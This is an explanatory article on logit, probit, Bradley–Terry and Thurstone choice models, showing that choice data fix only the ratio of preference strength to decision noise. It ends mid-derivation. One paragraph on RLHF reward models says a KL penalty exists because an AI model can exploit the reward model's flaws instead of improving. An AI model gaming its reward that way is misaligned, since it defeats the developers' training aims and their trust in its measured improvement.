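# Preference strength and decision noise in logit and probit choice models

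## How choice models turn choices into utilities

A discrete choice model is a statistical model that infers how much people value options from which options they pick. Transport economists fit such models to commuters' choices between car and train, psychologists to people's judgments of which of two weights is heavier, and AI developers to annotators' judgments of which of two chatbot answers is better. The model assigns each option a number, which economists call utility and people in other fields call score, worth or reward. Logit and probit are the two standard versions, and their users usually want to treat the difference between two utilities as a measure of how much better one option is than the other.

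That gap reflects both the strength of a person's preference and the noise in their choices. Suppose two people, Mira and Tom, each choose A over B 73% of the time, and their utilities are measured in the same unit. For Mira, A is worth 1 unit more than B, and each of her choices is subject to a random disturbance with a spread of 1 unit. For Tom, A is worth 3 units more, and the disturbance has a spread of 3. Tom's preference is three times as strong as Mira's, but his choices are three times as noisy, so the two differences cancel exactly. A standard logit fit to a long record of either person's choices gives a utility difference of about 1.

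Some terms keep the two apart. Preference strength, Δu, is the difference in utility between two options, as distinct from how often a person chooses one of them. Decision noise is everything random in the model's account of a choice, and the noise scale, σ, is the spread of that noise in units of utility. (Econometricians often work with a "scale parameter" instead, which is the inverse, 1/σ. A large scale parameter means little noise.)

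### The random utility model

The model behind all this supposes that an option's utility at the moment of choice has a steady part and a random part:

U_A = u_A + ε_A  and  U_B = u_B + ε_B

The person takes whichever option has the larger total. So A wins when u_A + ε_A > u_B + ε_B, which rearranges to

ε_B − ε_A < u_A − u_B = Δu

Only the difference between the two disturbances matters. Write that difference as σZ, where Z is a random number from some standard distribution and σ stretches or shrinks it. If F(z) is the probability that Z falls below z, then

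P(A over B) = Pr(σZ < Δu) = F(Δu/σ)

Mira's ratio is 1/1 and Tom's is 3/3, which is why both figures are 73%. Train writes in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, a standard textbook, that utility has "no natural level or scale". Choices of this kind alone cannot recover σ, no matter how many are observed.

Logit and probit differ in the distribution they give to Z.

| | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|
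| Distribution of Z | standard logistic | standard normal |
| F(z) | 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | Φ(z), the normal cumulative probability |
| Variance of Z | π²/3, about 3.29 | 1 |
| P(A over B) when Δu/σ = 1 | 73% | 84% |
| Δu/σ when P(A over B) = 73% | about 1.0 | about 0.61 |

Software for either model sets σ to 1, so the noise difference has a variance of π²/3 in a logit and 1 in a probit, and the reported utility difference is Δu/σ. An analyst who runs both models on the same data will get larger numbers from the logit, by a factor of about 1.6 where people split 73 to 27 and about 1.7 where they split 90 to 10, even though people's tastes are the same in both runs. Setting σ to 1 does not remove it from the model, and Bierlaire's course note *Derivation of the logit model* makes the same point about 1/σ.

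The normal distribution needs little introduction, but the logistic one looks like an odd thing to assume about a mind. It comes from a particular kind of noise on each option. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect some two dozen derivations, and the most relevant uses the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. Suppose the disturbances on A and B are independent Gumbel draws with the same spread σ. Then the probability that U_A falls below x is exp(−w_A e^(−x/σ)), with w_A = e^(u_A/σ), and likewise for B. To get the chance that A wins, integrate over every value U_A might take, each time multiplying by the chance that U_B lies below it. With the substitution t = e^(−x/σ), the integral becomes

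∫₀^∞ w_A e^(−(w_A + w_B)t) dt = w_A/(w_A + w_B)

and dividing top and bottom by w_A gives 1/(1 + e^(−Δu/σ)), the logit formula.

Hamilton and colleagues trace a psychological argument for choosing between probit and logit to Thompson and Singh, who in 1967 treated a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, its distribution tends to the normal, which leads to probit. If it is the largest of them, its distribution tends to one of three extreme-value distributions. The most notable of these is the Gumbel, which leads to logit choice probabilities. The argument rarely settles the choice in practice, because the fitted models are usually very similar.

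### One score per option: Bradley–Terry

The expression w_A/(w_A + w_B) is already the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo proposed it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 while looking for a way to compare things, such as foods, that have no natural measuring scale. Each option has a positive worth w, and its chance of beating another is its share of the two worths. Take logarithms and the model becomes

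log [P(A over B)/P(B over A)] = log w_A − log w_B

This model is a logit with one score per item and no other variables. The log odds of choosing A over B equal A's score minus B's. Each score is log w = u/σ, so it depends on the noise scale σ as well as the utility u.

*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) fits the model to 372 comparisons from a taste test of four variants of one product. Variant 2 beat variant 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%, and variants 3 and 4 were never compared. The fitted worths of variants 1 to 4 are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. They give variant 2 an 83% chance of beating variant 1, close to the observed 80%, and variant 3 a 62% chance of beating variant 4. The model can estimate the untested pair because it describes all six pairs with only three free parameters. Bradley tests this restriction against a model with a separate probability for every pair, and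 the restricted model passes easily (chi-square of 2.02 on 2 degrees of freedom).

So the model described the pattern of choices correctly, as far as 372 comparisons can show. The test does not show whether the tasters strongly preferred variant 2 or mildly preferred it and judged very consistently.

Duncan Luce and Daniel McFadden later turned the formula into a general theory of choice. In 1959 Luce, a psychologist, derived it for any number of options from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. McFadden, an economist, then brought the model into econometrics. He showed that, with independent and identically distributed noise, Luce's formula holds if and only if the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which he called Weibull. He recounts this result in his survey of the field, *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976).

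### Two numbers per option: Thurstone

Bradley–Terry gives each option a single number. Twenty-five years earlier, the psychologist Louis Thurstone had given each option two, a typical value and a standard deviation. His 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* is about judgements, such as which handwriting specimen is more excellent or which cylinder is heavier, rather than preferences. It starts from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens repeatedly does not always give the same answer. The perceived excellence of a specimen fluctuates around its typical value, and Thurstone called the standard deviation of those fluctuations the specimen's "discriminal dispersion". An ambiguous specimen, which looks very good on one day and mediocre on the next, has a larger dispersion than an unambiguous one.

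Let S_A and S_B be the typical values of two specimens, s_A and s_B their dispersions, and r the correlation between their fluctuations within one judgement. Let x be the point on the standard normal curve that matches the observed proportion of judgements for A (0.61 for 73%). The law of comparative judgement is then

S_A − S_B = x √(s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B)

The left side is preference strength. The square root is the noise scale for that pair, so this is the same probit model with the noise scale broken into parts.

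Thurstone set out five cases, ordered by how much the analyst assumes. Case III assumes that the correlation is zero but lets the dispersions differ, which reduces the square-root term to √(s_A² + s_B²). Case V also assumes that all dispersions are equal. With that common dispersion as the unit, the formula becomes S_A − S_B = 1.414x, and the analyst can calculate distances directly from the observed proportions.

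The choice between Case V and Case III can substantially change the estimated distance. Suppose people pick A over B 73% of the time. Under Case V, the distance between A and B is 0.87. If B is actually more ambiguous than A, with a dispersion of 3 to A's 1, the distance under Case III is 1.94, more than double. Both cases rank A above B. Thurstone thought Case V good enough for "rather coarse scaling" and wrote that its assumption of equal dispersions "should not be made without experimental test".

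Case V nevertheless became what most people mean by the Thurstone model, largely because of Frederick Mosteller's detailed treatment in 1951. Like Case V, the Gumbel derivation of Bradley–Terry assumes that every option's disturbance has the same spread.

In a companion article, *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone proposed measuring psychological distance in units of the dispersion of one chosen standard stimulus. He was thus explicitly using noise as his unit. Modern software does much the same when it sets σ to 1, but the choice of unit is less visible.

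### What the noise stands for

The symbol σ sometimes represents a person's unsteadiness, but it can also represent at least two other things, and the formula F(Δu/σ) does not distinguish between them.

One source of noise is the person's own inconsistency. Thurstone considered this case, in which the same observer judges the same pair on different days and answers differently. Lapses of attention, changes of mood and uncertainty about what one likes also produce this kind of noise.

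Another source of noise is whatever the analyst failed to record. Train bases his whole account of choice on this reading. In his account, the researcher observes only some of the factors behind a choice, but given all of them the choice is "fully determined". A commuter who takes the train when it rains and the bus when it doesn't is perfectly consistent, yet her choices look random in a data set that leaves out the weather. Adding rain to the data lowers σ, though nothing about the commuter has changed. On this reading, σ depends on both the person and the data set.

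The remaining source is disagreement between people whose choices the analyst has pooled. Suppose a hundred people each choose once, and 73 choose A. All hundred might waver as Mira does, or 73 might always take A and 27 always take B. McFadden points out that these accounts are formally equivalent, because one subject who draws a new utility function for each choice generates the same probabilities as an experimenter who draws people at random from a population with fixed but differing tastes. He counted this as an attraction of the model, since it lets economists keep their assumption that individuals are rational. But it also makes it harder to tell from choices how strongly people feel. Repeating the choice would help, since people with fixed tastes would all give the same answer both times, whereas people who wavered independently would do so only about 61% of the time.

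Pooling can also hide a disagreement completely. Bradley gives an example from his 1952 paper with Terry, in which two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets and each compared every pair of diets five times. One judge disliked diet 1, which won only 1 of its 10 comparisons while each of the others won 7. The other judge liked diet 1 best, and it won 7 of 10. The first judge's fitted odds favoured diet 2 over diet 1 by 9 to 1, while the second judge's favoured diet 1 over diet 2 by nearly 2 to 1. When the judges are pooled, the fitted odds favour diet 2 only slightly, at 1.7 to 1, and the diets do not differ significantly (a chi-square of 1.07 on 2 degrees of freedom). When each judge has separate scores, the chi-square for differences among diets rises to 9.58 on 4. The example has only thirty comparisons, but in general, opposed preferences look just like weak or noisy ones once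 they are averaged. Thurstone recognised this danger and thought it safe to apply his law to a group of judges only if the group was not "split in some curious way".

Noise from pooled tastes also varies from pair to pair. McFadden's example is a choice between a bicycle and a pony. People differ a good deal in how they feel about animals and machines, and those differences dominate the choice. They don't affect a choice between two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim, so the remaining noise is small. In the probit version of his model, the variance of the noise grows with the square of the gap between the options on any attribute about which tastes vary. A single σ for all pairs would therefore be wrong here even if every individual chose with perfect consistency.

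The review article *Dissecting the random component of utility* concludes from a considerable body of empirical work that noise variances are unlikely to be constant between people, within one person, or across times and places. It treats differences between people as only one component of a larger unobserved variability.

### From comparisons to the training of an AI system

Developers of large language models fit the same model to human judgements of text in reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, often a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, scores both responses, and training adjusts it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry.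 The difference between the two scores is the reward margin, which corresponds to Δu/σ above. The reward model then takes the annotators' place and scores responses written by the AI model. A learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, subject to a KL penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the AI model's starting behaviour. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and without it the AI model can exploit the reward model's flaws instead of improving. At this stage the size of a margin matters as well as its sign, because β sets how far the AI model can move from its starting behaviour for a given gain in reward. A large margin therefore changes the AI model's behaviour more than a small one, whether it came from a strong preference or from annotators who happened to agree.

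## What choice data determine and what must be assumed

Mira and Tom, who both chose A over B 73% of the time, are two of infinitely many possible cases, because every positive preference strength yields 73% at some noise scale. Economists call a quantity identified if two different values of it could not produce the same distribution of data. Econometricians have refined this idea in many ways, and Lewbel (2018) counts more than two dozen terms for it in *The Identification Zoo*, but the basic definition is enough here. Choices identify the ratio Δu/σ, but not Δu or σ separately.

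### Why more choices do not help

Take any set of choices between pairs of options. In comparison k the utilities differ by Δu_k, and y_k is 1 if the person takes the first option and 0 otherwise. If the disturbances are independent from one choice to the next, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(u, σ) = Σ_k [ y_k log F(Δu_k/σ) + (1 − y_k) log(1 − F(Δu_k/σ)) ]

Now multiply every utility, and σ as well, by the same positive number c. Each difference becomes cΔu_k, each ratio becomes cΔu_k/cσ, and c cancels. Every term in the sum keeps its value, so

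ℓ(cu, cσ) = ℓ(u, σ)

for every c and every data set. If one combination of utilities and noise fits the data best, so do all its multiples, and the likelihood is flat along the whole line that contains them.

Nothing in the argument depends on F, so it covers logit, probit and any other distribution. It also covers choices among many options. The person takes the option with the largest total u + ε, and multiplying all the totals by c leaves the same one on top. (Utilities have no natural zero either, since adding a constant to all of them changes no difference. Analysts deal with this by setting one option's utility to zero. Preference strength is itself a difference, so it loses nothing.)

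Calculus puts the result in a form closer to what software computes. Differentiating ℓ(cu, cσ) = ℓ(u, σ) with respect to c, at c = 1, gives

Σ_j u_j ∂ℓ/∂u_j + σ ∂ℓ/∂σ = 0

The log-likelihood has zero slope in the direction (u, σ), whatever the person chose. The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely, on average, the data determine the parameters. It is the expected outer product of the log-likelihood's slope vector with itself, so multiplying it by (u, σ) also gives zero. A matrix that turns a non-zero vector into zero is singular, meaning it has no inverse, and statisticians need that inverse to calculate standard errors.

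For a single choice by Mira, with Δu = 1 and σ = 1, the logit information matrix for Δu and σ has 0.197 on the diagonal and −0.197 off it. Each row sums to zero, so the matrix is singular. It remains singular with a million independent choices, which only multiply every entry by a million. Those choices would determine Δu/σ to within about 0.005, but Δu could still be any positive number.

Software may give no warning of this. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, simulated 1,000 choices by six agents among nine options, with noise scales drawn from a distribution centred on 2, then estimated the utilities and noise scales together without fixing a unit. Because his method was Bayesian, he also had to supply a prior, a probability distribution for the unknowns before any data come in. All the computational checks passed, but he needed axes running into the hundreds to plot the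 estimates, and he remarks that the "arbitrary prior model" was mostly what kept them finite. With a narrow prior, the same data would have appeared to yield a precise preference strength, but the precision would have come from the prior.

### What survives

This problem does not affect quantities that stay the same when u and σ are both multiplied by a positive constant c. These include choice probabilities, the sign of Δu, and Δu/σ, which is the strength of a preference measured in units of noise. If the noise is equally likely to favor either option, the option chosen more than half the time has the higher utility.

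Choice data also determine the ratios between coefficients, which applied economists mostly rely on. They usually write utility as a weighted sum of attributes such as price and travel time, with a coefficient β for each. Fitting a logit gives an estimate of β/σ for every attribute. Bierlaire writes this as the product of β and the inverse scale, and notes that only the product is identified. Dividing one estimate by another removes σ. The textbook chapter *Discrete choice models* works through an example with 2,929 choices between hypothetical train trips, from a Dutch survey of 1987. The estimated coefficients are 1.72 for an hour of travel and 0.327 for a euro of fare. They are hard to interpret separately, but their ratio implies that travellers would pay about 5.3 euros to save an hour. The same calculation gives 1 euro to avoid a change of train and 2.9 euros for a more comfortable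 class. These amounts are consistent with travellers caring intensely about both time and money or barely caring about either.

A choice probability holds only for the setting that produced the data. If Mira faces the same options in a noisier setting, where σ is 2 instead of 1, her choice probability falls from 73% to 62% even though her preferences are the same. For this reason, Bierlaire tells his students to remember that the scale is unidentified, especially when they apply a model in a specific context.

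The size of Δu/σ, unlike its sign, depends on the distribution the analyst assumes for the noise. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and C over D 99% of the time, with the same σ for both pairs. The second preference is 4.6 times as strong as the first under a logit model and 3.8 times as strong under a probit model. The two models differ most when choices are nearly unanimous, which is also where the data are least useful for deciding between them, because almost nobody picks the less popular option.

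### Choosing a unit and assuming constant noise

Setting σ to 1 for one person and one set of options is a normalisation, like choosing to measure in metres or feet. It rules out no pattern of choices and implies nothing about the person. The constant-variance assumption can be false, because it requires σ to be the same for all the people, pairs or conditions that the analyst wants to compare.

Normalizing the scale of utility and assuming constant variance are easy to confuse in practice, because both set the spread of a disturbance to 1. *Discrete choice models* keeps them separate in its derivation of the logit. It first gives each option's disturbance its own spread. Since the overall scale of utility is not identified, it then sets one of these spreads to 1, which fixes the unit of measurement without restricting the model. Finally, it adds a separate hypothesis about how people choose,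 homoskedasticity (constant variance), under which all the other spreads also equal 1.

Comparing preference strengths across pairs using choice frequencies requires an assumption about the noise scale σ. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and C beats D 73% of the time. If σ is the same for both pairs, then people prefer A to B more strongly than they prefer C to D, for any strictly increasing F. If σ may differ, the 90% could come from a slight preference that people act on very reliably, and the 73% from a strong one that they act on erratically.

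Data can sometimes contradict the assumption of constant variance. Suppose a logit with one σ describes choices among A, B and C, and people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Then A and B differ by 1 unit, as do B and C, so A and C must differ by 2 units and people must choose A over C 88% of the time. If the real figure were 80%, at least one of the model's assumptions would be wrong, possibly constant variance.

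In other cases, no choice data could contradict the equal-noise assumption. If Mira and Tom are given the same σ but separate utilities, adjusting the utilities can explain any choice frequencies they produce. The shared σ is still more than a normalisation, because the example measured both people's utilities in one unit, and in that unit Tom's noise was three times Mira's. Assuming equal noise therefore gives the wrong answer about how their preferences compare, even though it fits their choices perfectly.

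### One noise scale, one per person or one per pair

How much choice data determine about preference strength depends on how far the noise scale is free to vary. The ambiguity is smallest when a single σ applies to every choice. The data then leave only the overall unit of strength undetermined, and all strengths can still be compared with one another. If the fitted differences are 2 for A over B and 1 for C over D, the first preference is twice as strong as the second. The analyst does not know how large either is in absolute terms, but seldom needs to.

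When each person has separate utilities and a separate σ, choice data leave one scale per person undetermined. If we multiply all of Tom's utilities and his noise by 5 and leave Mira's alone, the model's predictions for both people stay the same. We can therefore infer from Tom's choices that he prefers A to B twice as strongly as B to C, but not that he prefers A to B more strongly than Mira does. For his simulated data, Betancourt sets one agent's noise scale to 1 and expresses the others relative to it. This works because his six agents share the same utilities, so differences in how consistently they choose can come only from noise. If the agents' utilities also differed, fixing one agent's scale would leave the others undetermined.

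A separate σ for every pair is the worst case, because then only the order of the options survives. To see why, take any utilities that put the options in the same order as the majority choices, with equal utilities where a pair splits exactly evenly. Let p be the proportion who choose A over B, and set the noise scale for that pair to

σ_AB = Δu / F⁻¹(p)

where F⁻¹(p) is the value of Δu/σ that produces the proportion p (1.0 for 73% in a logit). If most people choose A, then Δu and F⁻¹(p) are both positive, and if most choose B, both are negative. Either way σ_AB is positive, as a spread must be, and the model reproduces p exactly. (For an even split, any σ_AB will do.) Doing the same for every other pair gives a perfect fit, with whatever distances one likes.

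Every row of the table below fits the same data, in which people choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 88%.

| u_A − u_B | u_B − u_C | σ for A and B | σ for B and C | σ for A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 5 |

A standard logit would report the first row. Many analysts would reasonably prefer it because it is the simplest explanation, with a single noise scale accounting for all three proportions. But that preference for simplicity comes from the analyst. Based on the choices alone, A could lie above B by nine times the distance between B and C, or by a ninth of it.

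Even the order of the utilities depends on the majority choices being consistent. If most people chose A over B, B over C and C over A, no utilities would fit these choices, even with free noise scales.

Thurstone ran into the same difficulty in 1927. His full law lets every pair of specimens have its own correlation between the two fluctuations, which in effect gives each pair its own noise. He saw that each new proportion would then add a new unknown, so the unknowns would always outnumber the equations and the scaling problem would be "insoluble". He therefore assumed that the correlation was constant across the series.

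### Recovering trade-offs without a noise distribution

When the options' attributes are known, choice data can determine more than the order of preferences, even if the noise varies freely from pair to pair. This is because a person with no preference between two options chooses each half the time, whatever the value of σ. Suppose that each pair of trips in the train survey had its own noise scale. Most travellers would still choose the faster train when its extra fare was below the value they put on the time it saved, and the slower one when the extra fare was higher. If the majority switched sides at 5.3 euros per hour, then an hour would be worth 5.3 euros. The noise would affect only the size of the majority on either side of that price.

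In 1975 Charles Manski proposed an estimator that exploits this idea, called maximum score. It drops the logistic or normal distribution and requires only that the noise have a median of zero for every pair, so that the option with the higher utility wins more than half the time. Let x_k be the difference in attributes between the two options in comparison k, and b a candidate set of coefficients. The estimator looks for the b that maximises

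Σ_k (2y_k − 1) sgn(b · x_k)

where sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Each term is +1 if b predicts the choice correctly and −1 if it does not, so the score is the number of correct predictions minus the number of wrong ones.

Multiplying the coefficient vector b by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of any utility difference, so it doesn't change any predicted choice. The data therefore still don't determine the overall scale, and the analyst has to fix it, for instance by setting the length of b to 1. Maximum score can estimate the ratios of the coefficients but not their absolute size. Dropping the distributional assumption makes those ratios more robust, but it provides no information about σ.

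It also has drawbacks that logit does not. The method needs an attribute that varies in small steps. If the survey offered an hour's saving only for 4 or for 7 euros, and the majority switched between them, the value of an hour could be anything in that range. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices, not the square root as in logit, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four. A smoothed version that Joel Horowitz published in 1992 converges faster. Since the estimator uses only which option the model predicts for each choice, it yields no choice probabilities and no Δu/σ. An analyst who wants to know how decisively people favour the faster train has to assume some distribution for the noise again.

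### Thurstone's two unequal steps

Thurstone's model gives each item a dispersion that stays the same in all its comparisons, so it is less restrictive than a single σ for all pairs but more restrictive than a free σ for every pair. This structure makes it possible to learn something about relative noise. The older practice in psychology was to avoid the problem by treating it almost as an axiom that differences which observers notice equally often are equal. On this principle, if judges rate specimen B above A as often as they rate C above B, the difference between A and B is the same size as the difference between B and C.

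Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, built a counterexample from three handwriting specimens. Their ambiguity increases from A to B to C, with dispersions of 1, 1.5 and 2.25 in units of A's dispersion. He placed B 1 unit above A and C 1.5 units above B, so each step equals the dispersion of the lower specimen.

With uncorrelated fluctuations, as in Case III of his law, the proportions are

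P(B over A) = Φ(1/√(1² + 1.5²)) = Φ(0.555) = 71%

P(C over B) = Φ(1.5/√(1.5² + 2.25²)) = Φ(0.555) = 71%

In the second comparison, the distance and the noise are both 1.5 times as large as in the first. (The online text of the paper states the ratio of the steps as 2/3, but the distances it describes give 3/2.) An analyst who assumed equal dispersions would estimate both steps at 0.78 of the common dispersion and conclude that the specimens were evenly spaced.

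Comparing C directly with A would barely reveal the mistake. Equal dispersions predict that 86.6% of judgements will favour C, while Thurstone's unequal dispersions predict 84.5%, so a 50% error in the relative size of the steps changes this proportion by only about two percentage points. Even if the other two proportions were known exactly, it would take over a thousand judgements of this pair for the gap to reach two standard errors. An analyst with a few hundred judgements per pair could easily find that the equal-dispersion model fitted well and still be badly wrong about the distances.

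Thurstone also considered the reverse case, in which B and C have the same typical excellence, well above A's, but C is much more ambiguous than the other two. Judges might then prefer B to A 90 or 95% of the time but C to A only 70 or 80% of the time.

Whether it is safe to assume equal dispersions depends on the material being judged. Thurstone thought the assumption was probably safe for lifted weights, because experimenters used identical-looking cylinders and even kept them at the same temperature. He thought it was unlikely to hold for English compositions.

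### When each item has its own spread

To find out whether the dispersions are equal, the analyst has to estimate them. This is possible when each item is compared with several others, because an ambiguous item, meaning one with a large dispersion, shows a pattern across those comparisons. It beats weaker items less often than its typical value would suggest and also loses to stronger ones less often, so all its proportions are closer to 50%.

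Thurstone compared the number of unknowns in such an analysis with the number of observed proportions. Each of the n items has a typical value and a dispersion. Using one item's typical value as the zero and its dispersion as the unit leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. If judges compare every pair of items, there are n(n − 1)/2 proportions. Three items give three proportions for four unknowns, which is too few. Four items give six proportions for six unknowns, so the analysis needs at least four items. Estimating a correlation common to all pairs adds one unknown and raises the minimum to five.

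With three items, comparing C with A could show that the dispersions were not all equal, but not what they were. Even with enough proportions, it may not be possible to determine the dispersions. If four items all had the same typical value, all six proportions would be 50% whatever the dispersions were.

The method recovers only relative values. An analyst may learn that C's dispersion is 2.25 times A's, but not the absolute size of either, because multiplying all the typical values and dispersions by the same number leaves every choice proportion unchanged. Thurstone observed that each judgement involves at least two dispersions, so no dispersion can be observed on its own.

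The result also depends on using the normal distribution to convert each proportion into a distance. Another distribution would give different distances for the same proportions, and compression that looked like ambiguity might shrink or disappear. For a single observer, Thurstone treated normality as part of the definition of the psychological scale, but he argued that the definition was testable. If the items are spaced so that one item's fluctuations are normal, its neighbours' fluctuations should be normal too. For a group of judges, he admitted that normality was an assumption.

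Thurstone tried the method on real data in the early 1930s. *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* reports a study in which 250 pupils at a Chicago high school saw all 78 pairs of 13 nationalities and races and underlined the one in each pair they would rather associate with. He chose this subject because he expected the items to differ in ambiguity far more than weights or brightnesses do.

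His test for equal dispersions converts each proportion to a point x on the normal curve. Let x_1k be the value for item 1 against an opponent k, and x_2k that for item 2 against the same opponent. If all dispersions are equal, x_1k and x_2k differ by the same amount for every opponent, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line with slope 1. If item 1 is more ambiguous, its values are closer together and the slope differs from 1. In the pupils' data, the best-fitting lines did not have slope 1.

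The same compression gives an estimate of each item's dispersion. Thurstone showed that the standard deviation of an item's x values is roughly proportional to 1/(1 + s), where s is the item's dispersion and the average dispersion is 1. For "English" the standard deviation was 0.426, which gives a dispersion of about 1.3.

The fitted model missed the observed proportions by an average of 3.6 percentage points with equal dispersions and 2.5 with separate ones. Some improvement was expected because the second model had 24 free parameters rather than 12. But with 250 pupils, chance alone would shift an observed proportion by 1.5 to 2.5 points on average, depending on how far it was from 50%. The equal-dispersion model therefore missed by more than chance would explain, while the model with separate dispersions came close to that limit. The equal-dispersion model fitted the item "Jew" worst,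 and Thurstone concluded that the pupils' attitudes varied most on that item. Because each pupil answered each pair once, the dispersion includes disagreement between pupils.

The individual estimates were much less reliable than the overall improvement. Thurstone wrote that their probable errors were "undoubtedly large" and trusted them only for their order of magnitude. His formulas also relied on the dispersions being fairly similar. *A Solution for Case III of the Law of Comparative Judgment* (Burros and Gibson, 1954) later removed this restriction.

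### More than two options

When people choose among three or more options, the pattern of substitution between options gives further information about noise. If a bus line closes and nearly all its passengers move to the train and hardly any to the car, the unobserved reasons for liking the bus probably overlap with those for liking the train. The multinomial probit model allows for this overlap by letting the options' disturbances have unequal variances and be correlated. Even so, choice data alone cannot determine all of these variances and correlations.

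Choice data cannot identify every variance and covariance of the disturbances. With J options there are J(J + 1)/2 of them, but a choice depends only on differences between utilities. Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, takes one option as a reference and works with the J − 1 differences from it, which have J(J − 1)/2 variances and covariances. Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant also leaves every choice unchanged, so one of these parameters must be fixed to set the scale, which leaves at most J(J − 1)/2 − 1 to estimate.

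| Options | Variances and covariances in the model | Left after taking differences | Left after fixing the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 5 |

With two options, no free noise parameters remain, as with Mira and Tom. Researchers have often got the count wrong. Bunch cites a published study of travel choice that assumed one free noise parameter in a two-option probit, and he found specification errors in a significant proportion of the applications he reviewed. *Discrete choice models* states the correct general formula but gives three free parameters instead of two for three options.

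Having the right number of parameters does not guarantee that choices can determine them either. Suppose commuters choose between a red bus, a blue bus and a car. The two buses have disturbances with the same variance, and these may be correlated with each other, while the car's disturbance is independent of both. In one version, all three variances are 1.5 and the correlation between the buses is 0.33. In another, each bus has a variance of 2.5, the car has a variance of 0.5, and the correlation is 0.6. Relative to the car, each bus has a noise variance of 3 and the two buses have a covariance of 2 in both versions, so with the same average utilities they predict identical choices. Choices therefore cannot determine whether the car is as noisy as a bus or has a fifth of its variance. After fixing the scale, the model has two noise parameters, as many as the count allows, but choices can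 determine only one. Bunch recounts that a standard book on the probit model printed this model in 1979 and a simulation study used it in 1982, before Dansie pointed out the error in 1985.

Even a correctly specified model allows different descriptions of the noise. Bunch illustrates this with estimates from 1,353 commuters in Washington who chose between driving, sharing a ride and taking the bus. In one normalisation, one option has no noise and the disturbances of the other two have a correlation of about 0.4. In another, all three disturbances are independent and their variances are in the ratio 1 to 1.38 to 0.82. The two descriptions are algebraically equivalent, so they fit the choices equally well. An analyst who wants to say that commuters are more erratic about one way of travelling than another needs other grounds for choosing between the descriptions. Bunch advises estimating the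 noise in the differences between options first, and only then asking which descriptions of the individual options are compatible with it.

Parameters that are identified in principle can still be very hard to estimate. According to Keane (1992), in *A Note on Identification in the Multinomial Probit Model*, identification is "extremely tenuous" unless the model contains exclusion restrictions, meaning variables that affect the utility of some options and not others. For example, a bus fare may affect only the utility of the bus. When the fare rises, the analyst can see where bus passengers go while the car and the train stay the same. The formal conditions for identification do not require such variables, so a model can satisfy them all and still have an almost flat likelihood. According to the documentation for SAS, a statistics package, the program's normalisation identifies the model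 in principle, but with more than three options estimation often fails to converge until the user imposes further restrictions. Unlike a choice of unit, these restrictions are claims about how noisy the options are relative to one another, and the accuracy of the estimated utilities depends on whether those claims are true.

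## Comparing estimates between groups, conditions and data sets

A logit coefficient estimates β/σ, the strength of a preference divided by the group's decision noise, so two groups with the same preferences can have different coefficients. Researchers often fit the same model to two groups, such as men and women or patients and caregivers, and treat any gap between the coefficients as a difference in what the groups value. Suppose every attribute matters twice as much to the first group as to the second, but the first group's noise is three times as large. The first group's estimated coefficients will then be a third smaller, and a researcher who compares them will wrongly conclude that the attributes matter less to that group.

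### Promotions among biochemists

Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, showed how this problem could produce an apparent case of discrimination. He used records of 301 male and 177 female biochemists who had been assistant professors at American universities, with one observation for each person in each year until promotion. The outcome is promotion rather than a choice between goods, but the model has the same form. A steady part and a random part add up to a propensity for promotion, and promotion follows when the total crosses a threshold. Separate logits for men and women gave these coefficients:

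| | Men | Women | Women's as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in post | 1.909 | 1.408 | 0.74 |
| Years in post, squared | −0.143 | −0.096 | 0.67 |
| Selectivity of undergraduate college | 0.216 | 0.055 | 0.25 |
| Number of articles | 0.074 | 0.034 | 0.46 |
| Prestige of department | −0.431 | −0.371 | 0.86 |

Each additional article raised the odds of promotion in a given year by about 8% for men and 3.5% for women. This was the only statistically significant difference among the five (a chi-square of 5.37 on 1 degree of freedom). Taken at face value, it means women got about half as much credit for each article.

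However, all five coefficients are smaller for women, which is what greater noise would produce. Allison had reason to expect more noise among women because their careers in this period were more varied than men's, so factors missing from the data may have mattered more to their promotions.

To allow for this, he assumed that the true coefficients were the same for both sexes, set σ to 1 for men, and let it be 1/(1 + δ) for women. With G equal to 1 for women and 0 for men, the model is

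log odds of promotion = (a + dG + Σ_j β_j x_j)(1 + δG)

The estimate of δ was −0.26, which makes women's noise scale 1.35 times men's. This model fits almost as well as two separate logits (a chi-square of 7.10 on 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.13). Without δ, the same comparison gives a chi-square of 11.6 on 5 degrees of freedom (p of about 0.04). So we can reject equal coefficients if we assume equal noise, but not if we let the noise differ. When Allison also let the coefficient on articles differ between the sexes, the difference in noise was no longer significant.

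### How an omitted variable shrinks a coefficient

Allison's explanation relies on unmeasured factors, and in a probit model their effect is easy to derive. Let the propensity be

y* = βx + γw + e

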